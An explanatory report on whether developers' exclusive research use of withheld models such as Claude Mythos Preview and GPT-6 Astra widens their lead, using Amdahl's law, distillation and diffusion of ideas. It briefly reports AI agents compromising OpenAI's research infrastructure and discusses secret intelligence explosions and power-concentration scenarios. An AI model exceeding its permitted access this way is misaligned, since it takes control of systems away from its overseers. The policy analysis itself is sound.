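# How exclusive use of withheld AI models for research affects a developer's lead

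## Withheld models and how AI research is done

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and sell access to them. After training a new model, the company keeps it to itself for some weeks or months, and in a few cases never offers it for general sale. A withheld model is a trained model that its developer uses but does not offer to the general public, either temporarily or permanently. Internal deployment is a developer's use of any of its models inside the company, including those the public can already buy.

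Internal deployment has drawn attention because AI models have become useful for building other models. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. While a developer withholds its strongest model, it therefore has a research tool that its rivals lack.

### Why developers hold models back

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the companies behind the best-known chatbots each keep their models internal for months while staff test them for safety, measure what they can do and refine them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model with gold-medal skill at the leading mathematics competition and did not plan to release that model for months.

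A developer that has delayed a model's release may decide not to release it at all for fear of misuse. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who use them to break in, and the same is largely true of skill in biology.

Cost also limits access, since a large model needs a great many chips to answer millions of users. Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview, the withheld model in the first case below, at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The public model that followed cost less than half as much. Even then, Anthropic was unsure it had enough capacity to serve the model, and planned to remove it from flat-rate subscriptions after two weeks. However, Anthropic gave misuse as its main reason for keeping Mythos Preview off the market.

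Companies also withhold models for commercial advantage. AI Frontiers argued that a company has little reason to sell competitors a tool that speeds up its own research, and even less as the tool improves. Google's engineers, for instance, had a coding assistant that was trained on the company's private data and that outsiders could not buy. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company is holding a model back for safety or for profit, but the distinction may not matter for measuring its lead, because the head start is the same either way.

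### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first gave its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that a developer publishes about a model, Anthropic had spent the previous 24 hours checking that the model would not damage internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said that it would not make it generally available. In tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

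Access went instead to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organisations. Some partners had already used the model for several weeks. Google, which builds rival models, was also a launch partner, but the terms of access allowed only cybersecurity work, so it could use Mythos Preview to search its software for vulnerabilities but not to design a better Gemini. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

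The public got a model of this class a week later, on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put the time from restricted to public access at less than three months. Anthropic's staff had first used such a model widely in February, fifteen weeks before the public release.

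Even so, outsiders had less access than Anthropic's researchers. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists frontier AI development among the subjects they screen for, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on a stronger model's answers). If a user of the Claude app asked for help with the software for a very large training run, or with the design of an AI chip, an older and weaker model answered. Programmers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal by default. Anthropic said that it did not want to speed up developers who might lack matching safeguards, and that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models.

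According to Anthropic at launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions triggered no classifier, and in those sessions the public model performed as well as the restricted one. The company also described its screen on AI development as narrow, with no effect on the vast majority of AI research. But the work it does affect is the important part for a rival lab, whose business is large training runs and chips. General release therefore ended exclusive use of the model for most purposes, but much of that exclusivity remained for AI development, which is the use that affects the developer's lead.

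Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic responded by disabling them for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees, so it applied to internal deployment as well as sales. Anthropic later restored access and has continued to release models in pairs. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the second pair on 1 September, with Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. The third pair followed in November, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* again describes a single model behind both names. By the autumn, then, Anthropic was withholding a set of permissions rather than a whole model, as it had in February.

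### Astra

OpenAI's case is shorter, and its dates are less complete. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use AI, shows that the company was running experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July 2026. That day, it shut down part of its training system after discovering that AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI restored the system under tighter restrictions, and until 6 August most of the computing power Astra used went to testing the new safety and security measures.

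A developer cannot always use its own withheld model freely. On 7 August OpenAI found early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in the company's risk policy, and confined the model to higher-security research environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved about 85% of that capacity to experiments on other models.

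All these figures concern experiments on Astra. OpenAI does not state there when its researchers began using Astra as a tool for their other work, the date needed to measure a head start. The end of the head start is clearer. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 45 days after the July shutdown. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got access that day, and paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers were due to follow over the next few days. The released version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a program that proves a flaw can be exploited.

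### How a model gets better

The value of a few weeks of exclusive use depends on how the developer makes its next model. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. A new model can improve on the last because the developer used more computing power or found better data or methods. Most of AI researchers' work is finding better data and methods and making sure they work before a costly final training run.

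Anthropic divides the work of AI development into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training, while research includes deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Anthropic also holds that major new ideas come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

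*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the work of a leading AI company more finely, into more than sixty tasks. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task. Epoch AI grouped the tasks into six phases of the research cycle: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It had considered sorting them by stage of training, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would have turned up in every stage. OpenAI has since used the six phases to classify the work its researchers give to AI agents.

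For example, suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it were trained on easy problems first. Someone has to decide whether the idea deserves people and chips that other projects also want. The researcher then designs a test by choosing how to rank the problems, how large a model to try and what would count as success. The team builds the code and the sorted dataset, then runs the experiment by training several small models, some with the new order and some without, while watching for crashes and failing hardware. Next, the team analyzes whether the difference is real and whether it is likely to persist in a model a thousand times larger. Finally, the researcher communicates the finding to the colleagues planning the next big model, who decide whether to drop the idea, test it at a larger scale or use it in the final training run.

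OpenAI stresses that a failure at any step can hold up the whole research loop. This matters because AI helps more with some phases than others. OpenAI's agents do far more coding, troubleshooting and monitoring of runs than high-level planning, and none of this work reduces the number of chips a training run needs.

### Measuring speed and distance

Because of that unevenness, this report distinguishes labour uplift from acceleration. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI raises what a researcher gets done in a given time. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. That would be a labour uplift of 4, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Acceleration is the factor by which a developer's overall rate of capability progress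 exceeds an earlier rate. A company that fits two years of progress into one has an acceleration of 2, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Acceleration is usually smaller than labour uplift because a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

Computing power, or compute, also comes in two kinds. The developer uses training compute to train the final model, for instance in a single run that occupies a large data centre for months. It uses research compute for experiments beforehand, such as those with the small mathematics models in the example above. The same chips can often be used for either, so a company has to choose how to divide them.

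A compute multiplier is an improvement in methods that gives the result of a larger training run from the same computing power. If a new method achieves with 10,000 chips what used to take 20,000 chips running for the same length of time, its multiplier is 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the multipliers found so far. A developer that triples its training compute and finds two independent improvements, with multipliers of 2 and 1.5, raises its effective compute by a factor of 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9. Epoch AI notes that some forecasts of AI progress simply extrapolate effective compute. Nobody knows, however, how much effective compute a model would need to match the best human researchers. A withheld model that is good at research would be useful mainly for helping its developer find multipliers sooner or with fewer experiments.

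One developer's lead over another can be measured in two ways. The capability lead is the amount of progress between them. For example, one company might have four times the effective compute of another. The calendar lead is the time the follower needs to make that much progress. Anthropic was estimating a calendar lead when it predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

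Exclusive use of a better model for research may increase a developer's lead, leave it unchanged or reduce it, and which of these happens can depend on whether the lead is measured in capability or in time. If a company has four times its rival's effective compute, and the rival's effective compute grows fourfold each year, the rival needs a year to reach the company's current level. If AI tools raise both companies' growth to sixteenfold a year, the leader still has four times its rival's effective compute, but its calendar lead falls to six months. To stay a full year ahead, it would need 16 times the rival's effective compute.

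## The argument that exclusive use widens the lead

People who expect withheld models to widen their developer's lead describe a cycle in which each model helps build the next, and the developer always gets to use the next one first. The argument's premises are as follows.

1. A developer's staff can use its best model before anyone outside the company can.
2. With that model, they get through research faster than they would with the best public one.
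3. Faster research gives the developer a better next model, or the same model sooner.
4. Rivals work with weaker tools in the meantime, so their own research speeds up less.
5. The developer puts the next model to the same use before its rivals have caught up.

The conclusion is that the developer's lead grows with every round.

All five premises are empirical, but some are much easier to check than others. Release dates mostly show who had a model first. Checking whether the model sped up the developer's research requires estimating what the same researchers would have achieved without it. A rival is at a disadvantage only if nothing it can build or buy matches the leader's withheld model, which is hard to judge because rivals withhold models too. In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) notes that Google and Meta may have good unreleased models, and that Meta reportedly also spends billions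 of dollars a year on Claude.

If the first four premises held just once, the developer would gain a head start that rivals might later reduce. For the lead to keep growing, all five premises have to hold in round after round. According to Liberty, the main question is whether the private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses".

### Automating the scarcest labour

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the economic case in April 2025. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. They argued that a company whose model could do this work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The income from selling access to the model could look small by comparison, especially to a company aiming for artificial general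 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people.

Stix and colleagues connected this to a "winner takes all" dynamic, a phrase that covers two mechanisms in their report. The first is economies of scale. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train but only a few cents per question to run, so a company that gets ahead can serve a huge market cheaply and leave little for the runner-up. A company benefits from this mechanism by selling as widely as possible, so the mechanism cannot explain why a company would hold its model back.

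The other mechanism is a research cycle in which whoever has the best automated researchers improves them fastest. The first company to reach AGI might gain an advantage that no follower could overcome. On this view, a leader has good reason to keep its strongest systems off the market, where competitors could use them, and to stop publishing information about them. AI Frontiers drew the same conclusion four months later.

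Stix and colleagues worked through a hypothetical case. They took an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and supposed that an internal model raises this to ninefold. Efficiency would then triple in six months instead of a year, because 9^0.5 = 3. Stix and colleagues call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but by this report's definition of acceleration it is a doubling.

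The example can be extended by adding a rival that starts level with the company and stays at the old pace. After one year, the company's efficiency is three times the rival's, and the rival needs another year to reach the level the company has reached. After two years, it is nine times the rival's, and the rival needs two more years. A constant speed-up is enough to widen the lead, even if the model gets no better at research, provided that only one side has the speed-up.

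With only three months of exclusive use, the effect is much smaller. The company makes six months of ordinary progress and so gains three months on its rival. If it then releases the model and the rival speeds up equally, the rival can make those three months of ordinary progress in six weeks. The lead grows again only when the company has another withheld model to use. The lead therefore widens steadily only if periods of exclusive use follow one another closely, or if each new model speeds up research more than the one before.

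OpenAI has had nearly back-to-back periods of exclusive use. On 8 September 2026, five days after announcing Astra, it presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids. Outsiders had only just gained access to Astra, but OpenAI had produced the solution with an unreleased model that it described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", running as roughly 10,000 agents at once. Liberty cautions that Astra may not have helped to build the newer model, since the timing may not fit. If it did not, the two announcements support the argument's first premise but do not show that one model helps to build the next.

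A model could help its successor by speeding up computation as well as by improving training methods. Liberty also describes how OpenAI used its models to design and program its Jalapeño chip. On selected parts of a language model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing versions by human experts. Such gains would let a developer run more experiments on the same hardware, though a result for selected components is weak evidence of the speed of a whole training run.

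Stix and colleagues had less evidence when they argued that companies were already keeping models to themselves, and they acknowledged that little was public. Their best example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. They also pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to make superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, its first and only product. The head starts in 2026 were shorter, at fifteen weeks for Mythos Preview's class of model and, according to OpenAI, "weeks" for Astra. But GPT-4 could do very little AI research, so six months of exclusive use was probably less useful than a few weeks with either of the newer models.

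### Patel on the incentive to withhold

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, has given the fullest account of why these periods of exclusive use might lengthen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he predicts that the leading companies will eventually stop releasing anything close to the models they use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human work. He expects the disadvantages of release to grow sharply while its benefits shrink.

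To release a model, a company already has to build classifiers against misuse, design the product, arrange secure service through its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model to do things that customers want but its researchers do not, such as making animated videos or slides. All of this takes effort away from the next model. Patel regards the resulting delay as good for humanity, but a company racing to automate research would see it as lost time.

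He also expects releasing models to cause political problems. He estimates that AI will be able to do some white-collar jobs from start to finish within a year or two. If every release then threatened another group of workers, the public or the government might turn against the companies. A company that used the same model only for its own research would attract much less attention.

Patel argues that the income from release would matter less, because a company can earn far more in the long run by being first to superintelligence than by selling somewhat more of what it has now. He cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, in a passage that *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates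 that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Patel infers that companies like Anthropic are really research companies that serve customers along the way, and that one day they will no longer need those customers.

It is hard to tell from the letter when that day will come. If Anthropic accounts for a third of Claude's use, outsiders account for two thirds, and their payments help buy the chips used for research. A company that stopped selling its best model would have to rely on sales of weaker models, while rivals might still be selling their best, or persuade investors to make up the lost revenue. Patel's forecast is most plausible for a company far enough ahead that its second-best model would sell well.

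Patel also argues that faster progress widens the lead even if release schedules stay the same, because the same delay covers more capability. Suppose a company always releases a model three months after its staff start using it. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the staff are ahead of the public by a factor of about 1.4, and if growth rises to sixteenfold a year, they are ahead by a factor of 2. Patel expects the delay to lengthen too, and would counter this with a rule that a model must be public for 90 days before its developer may use it to build a successor.

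This calculation measures the gap between a company's internal and public models, and the company's rivals may not be as far behind as the public. A competitor that relies on buying access to Claude or ChatGPT falls behind as the gap grows, but one with an equally good withheld model does not, even if both companies move further ahead of their customers. Patel's account of incentives therefore explains why outsiders might be left with weaker tools, but the claim that one developer pulls away from the others needs separate evidence.

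So far the companies have kept releasing their models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week as Astra's launch. In a post at the time, quoted in Reece's *Astra* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the world needs to understand how models perform in real use. His post conflicts with Patel's forecast, but it only states an intent, and Patel argues that the incentives will change.

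By late November there were signs of a change, although the reason was safety. An Axios investigation with more than two dozen sources, summarised in Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), found that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models were safe to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or whether to train them at all. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* had warned in mid-2026 that well-meant delays could do harm by widening the gap between internal and public AI.

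### Sottiaux on Astra

The most direct testimony from inside a company came from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. On 5 September 2026, two days after Astra's launch, he wrote on X that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some of its plans forward by six months and would ship the results at DevDay, its developer conference, instead of in mid-2027. Liberty reproduces the post.

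The post is good evidence that someone senior at OpenAI saw exclusive use as a commercial advantage and thought general release had ended at least part of it. It is much weaker evidence that Astra widened OpenAI's lead in AI research. Sottiaux was writing about products due to ship at a conference, and a company can finish a product early without getting closer to its next model. He referred to some plans and did not describe the others. He also had a new model to promote, and boasting about what it had done for OpenAI was a good way to do that.

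The post also contains no comparison. Measuring Astra's contribution would require knowing how the same teams would have done with OpenAI's previous model, or with the best model they could have bought. Measuring a change in OpenAI's lead would also require knowing how much its rivals sped up over the same weeks. Finishing a product six months ahead of schedule would not add six months to OpenAI's lead over Google if Google had also sped up.

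The six months are also puzzling because OpenAI states that it rolled Astra out internally only weeks before launch. A few weeks of faster work could bring a product forward by half a year if the speedup was enormous, but there are more ordinary explanations. The original dates may have been cautious, or some of the products may have needed a model as capable as Astra to run on, in which case the staff did not have to work any faster.

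OpenAI's two examples of internal use are believable savings of time, but they do not settle whether exclusive use widens a developer's lead, because neither is an experiment on how to train a better model. In one, engineers used Astra to find a memory problem that was slowing down Codex in a test environment. Their fix cut the delay per turn to one twenty-fifth of what it had been, while using about 30% more memory at peak. In the other, developer and marketing staff turned three hours of footage from several cameras into a promotional video.

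### Why holders of the argument fear concentrated power

Patel, like Stix and colleagues, worries less about the commercial advantage than about the risk that a company with a growing private lead will gain power that nobody outside it can check.

One argument is that exclusive use widens the lead by keeping progress secret. Until now, outsiders have been able to follow AI progress partly by watching companies buy chips and build data centres. Stix and colleagues argue that if internal models produced rapid progress through better software alone, there might be no such signs, and a company could go through an "intelligence explosion", a burst of self-reinforcing AI progress, without anyone outside noticing. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a secret explosion as somewhat unlikely but plausible. It acknowledges that companies have rarely had internal models much better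 than their public ones, but predicts that this will change once the best systems are used mainly for research and older or narrower models bring in revenue.

Another reason is that very few people might control the model. Stix and colleagues distinguish between access for the whole company, for selected teams, and for a handful of leaders. The smallest group worries them most, because AI can replace the employees whose cooperation a leader would otherwise need. Corporate abuses usually involve many people and leave written records, and staff who object can talk to the press or refuse to work. A company could train its AI workers not to strike. In the report's most extreme scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the next model, gradually start using it for their own ends, and eventually become able to challenge an elected government. This hypothetical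 scenario assumes systems that surpass top human experts at political persuasion and cyber operations.

Finally, the public would be judging AI by out-of-date models. Voters, regulators and other businesses prepare for what they can see, and AI Frontiers warned that policymakers might never see the models with the most influence on the economy and security. In the discussion beneath *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, the author adds that if companies keep to their usual release schedule while their research accelerates, staff will see smooth progress while everyone else sees larger and larger jumps.

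The events of 2026 only partly fit this picture. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but did not keep it secret, and OpenAI said publicly that it had a model stronger than Astra. Outsiders knew roughly what these models could do, though largely from the developers' own descriptions.

Power could also become concentrated even if no company pulled ahead. If two developers stayed level and both kept their best models for internal use, each would limit what the other could do alone, but governments and the public would still see only the developers' older models.

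## The arguments that the lead stays small or closes

Even if developers keep their best models for internal research, one company will not necessarily pull away from the rest. The models may speed up research only slightly, because much of the work does not depend on them, or rivals may soon obtain whatever the leader gains.

### Research at the pace of its slowest parts

The doubt about speed is usually expressed in terms of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Gene Amdahl (1967) argued against relying on machines with many processors, because some steps of a program have to run one after another and extra processors don't speed those up. The general form of the law is that if a tool speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

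Suppose a research project takes 100 days without AI, and AI can speed up only the work that fills 50 of them. A model that does this work ten times as fast cuts those 50 days to 5, so the project takes 55 days and runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even a model that did the work instantly would leave the other 50 days, so no model could make the project run more than twice as fast.

The effect on a lead is smaller still, because rivals have AI tools too. If the best public model does the same half of the work five times as fast, a rival using it finishes in 60 days, against 55 for the developer with the withheld model. Although the withheld model is twice as fast at its tasks, the developer's research runs only 9% faster than the rival's, a gain of about one month of progress a year.

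Anthropic has run into this kind of limit itself. Its March 2026 *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that each engineer's code output had tripled in a year and that checking the code had become a bottleneck. Customers described the same problem, saying their developers were stretched thin and skimmed many changes instead of reading them closely.

Anthropic responded by automating part of the checking. A team of AI agents now looks for bugs in nearly every proposed change to the company's code, and each review takes about 20 minutes on average. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as wrong. In one case the agents flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication. But a person has to approve each change, and in June Anthropic still described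 human review as a new bottleneck, citing Amdahl's law. Staff were also coming up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

By October, human attention in general was scarce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

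If agents spend 80% of a session waiting, making them infinitely fast would shorten it by only a fifth, a 1.25x speed-up. A more capable model could shorten it further by needing less help. Some of the waiting is also harmless, since an agent may sit idle while its user works with another agent.

Some of the remaining human work may resist automation altogether. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, which would leave people with the hard-to-define work between tasks. He cites programming as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and ship moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off. He also worries that researchers who rely on the same or similar models will end up with similar ideas. A company whose staff all use one withheld model might be especially prone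 to this, though Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a small language model predicts text, but that a better score does not always mean a model people find more useful. The best researchers get many improvements to work together in one system, which he considers a very different skill. He expects more agents to bring more repetition and waste, and progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Even so, he predicted at least a year of rapid progress.

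Anthropic thinks the human share of the work could become much smaller. It estimates that setting directions, including choosing problems, is a single-digit percentage of the work, and argues that progress would still compound if Claude did the rest but never learned to set directions well. If the human share were 5%, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 20 times instead of 2. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large a share of the work AI cannot speed up. Measuring that share in human effort also leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments. Economists have modeled formally how far scarce computing power limits research in this way.

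### Moving effort to the bottleneck

A company can ease its bottlenecks by changing what its employees work on. At Anthropic, the share of interactive Claude sessions that employees spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Employees with at least a year at the company were also 50% more likely to change departments in any given month of 2026 than in 2025. One product design team gave AI the job of writing short texts for the website and began writing prompts and tests for Claude instead.

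Reassigning staff can increase a company's output, but only up to the limit set by Amdahl's law. Imagine a company with 50 programmers and 50 reviewers, in which AI makes the programmers ten times as productive. If everyone keeps the same job, the company finishes no more work than before, because the reviewers were already busy. If 41 programmers become reviewers, the remaining nine can write almost enough code for 91 reviewers, and output rises by a factor of 1.8, the same speed-up as in the 100-day project. To get more than that, the company has to change how the work is done.

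A developer can automate the bottleneck, as Anthropic partly did with code review. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much research and development AI performs. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26% of this work in September 2026. Narayanan pointed out that the share at the highest level of automation on Anthropic's scale was still zero.

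If AI automates more of the research, exclusive use becomes more valuable. Suppose AI can speed up 90 of the project's 100 days instead of 50. The project then takes 19 days with the withheld model, which works ten times as fast as a person, and 28 days with the public model, which works five times as fast. The leader's research is now 47% faster than the rival's, up from 9%, even though neither model works any faster than before.

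A company can also use more of what AI has made abundant in place of what is still scarce. Instead of thinking hard about which of ten designs to test, a researcher can have AI write the code for all ten. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for evidence of such substitution in Anthropic's code output. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI. If each piece of research also needed a fixed amount of other work, their code output could at most double, because the other work would then fill all their time. Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise.

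Kwa concluded that researchers can partly substitute code for other work. In one of his scenarios, AI makes coding about 23 times as fast, researchers reduce coding to 17% of their time, and they get 2.75 times as much research done, more than the factor of 2 that Amdahl's law would allow. This conclusion depends on the extra code being useful, and Kwa accepts that AI may write longer programs than necessary, or programs of little value. For the limit from Amdahl's law to fit the eightfold figure, at least three quarters of the code would have to be padding. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

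Developers may also want to keep some bottlenecks. Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it gives people enough opportunities to oversee the process and stay in control. A developer that insists on human approval gives up some of the speed its withheld model could provide, and a less careful rival might not do the same.

### Using the leader's model to catch up

Faster research does not secure a lead if competitors can use the results. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then releases GPT-8. A competitor can use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. The economics researcher Parker Whitfill, who gives this example, calls a developer that builds on a leader's released models or ideas in this way a "fast follower." In his example, the follower ends up ahead, having spent far less on research.

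The follower saves money, but it may not get ahead. OpenAI can also use GPT-8 to build GPT-9, and can start before releasing GPT-8. To reach the next level first, the follower would need some other advantage, perhaps more chips bought with the money it saved. Access to GPT-8 also does not include the methods OpenAI used to make it, so the follower would have to work many of them out, though with GPT-8's help. The follower therefore seems more likely to catch up than to overtake, which would still be enough to stop the leader's advantage from growing with each round.

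The leader's most obvious defence is to keep GPT-8 for itself. It could sell a weaker general model, a strong model with narrow skills, or only the products that GPT-8 helps to make. This would protect its research advantage, but the leader would give up sales of its best model.

Rationing access to a model would cost the leader less than withholding it. If automated research needs a great deal of computing power, the leader can sell customers enough use for their ordinary work but not enough to run a large research operation. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took roughly 10,000 agents working at once, and a limit on each customer's use could prevent work at that scale. A rival might evade the limit by opening many accounts, so the leader would also have to know who its customers were.

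The leader could instead sell the model widely and stop competitors from using it to build AI. Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown how to do this, legally or technically. Anthropic has since tried both, through its terms of service and the classifiers on Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifiers don't affect most AI research, so a rival may still be able to get help with many smaller steps, especially ones that look like ordinary programming.

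Competitors can also learn from a model's answers by training their own models on them, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds this the most promising of the methods it considers for companies trying to keep up with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek had needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on many of its R1 model's skills to smaller models.

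Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a follower get close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy, and the savings are much larger on some tests than on others. Distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse elsewhere. Followers would still need their own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning skills. Distillation also requires the stronger model's answers, so a leader can prevent it by withholding the model.

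Withholding a model does not protect it against theft. Whitfill said that a lead could also break down if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and he thought this likely. A rival with the weights could run the model on its own chips, without the owner's classifiers or usage limits, and could train it further. It would need enough chips to do so, and it would have only the stolen version while the owner built the next one.

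### How ideas spread without the model

A rival can benefit from the leader's research without access to the leader's model. Epoch AI describes several ways methods spread between companies. Researchers gossip with friends at other companies, and some change employers and take what they know with them. Rivals also reconstruct methods from what the leader has made public. Sometimes they only need to learn that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company has succeeded, others put serious effort into doing the same.

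AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an early example of a system that outsiders largely reproduced from limited public information. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design, but DeepMind did not publish the exact architecture and training methods until the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90%, after training with roughly half the computing power.

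Something similar happened in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering). Several other developers had reasoning models within months, some built with several times less computing power. Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

These intervals between public dates probably understate the leader's head start, because OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. Rivals could hardly respond to o1 before they knew about it. The same would apply to a secret model today, but developers have announced several of the models they withheld, and rivals learn from each announcement what is possible.

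Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having much less computing power. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training, so they evidently cannot copy everything they need. The leaders also get ideas from others by reading published research and hiring from smaller competitors.

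This argument is mainly about companies far behind in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Google and OpenAI have no such gap to close, so a borrowed idea could be enough for either to catch up with the other. Epoch AI says it cannot rule out even the smaller companies catching up, especially if there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

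Developers are concerned enough about ideas spreading to rivals that they redact what outsiders publish about them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals don't yet have all of this information and could benefit from it even without access to its models.

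### Speed and secrecy

Even if a withheld model speeds up a developer's research, its lead can stop growing if rivals soon learn the results. Suppose two developers start level, and a withheld model makes one of them work 1.8 times as fast. If its rival learns and can use everything it discovers three months later, the lead stops growing at three months. The leader makes 5.4 months of progress at the old pace in that time, so its capability lead is larger than it would have been without the model, but that lead also stops growing.

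Suppose the withheld model makes research only 1.1 times as fast, but nothing leaks. The developer gains 1.2 months of progress on its rival every year. After five years its lead is six months, which is larger than the lead of the much faster developer whose discoveries leaked, and it is still growing.

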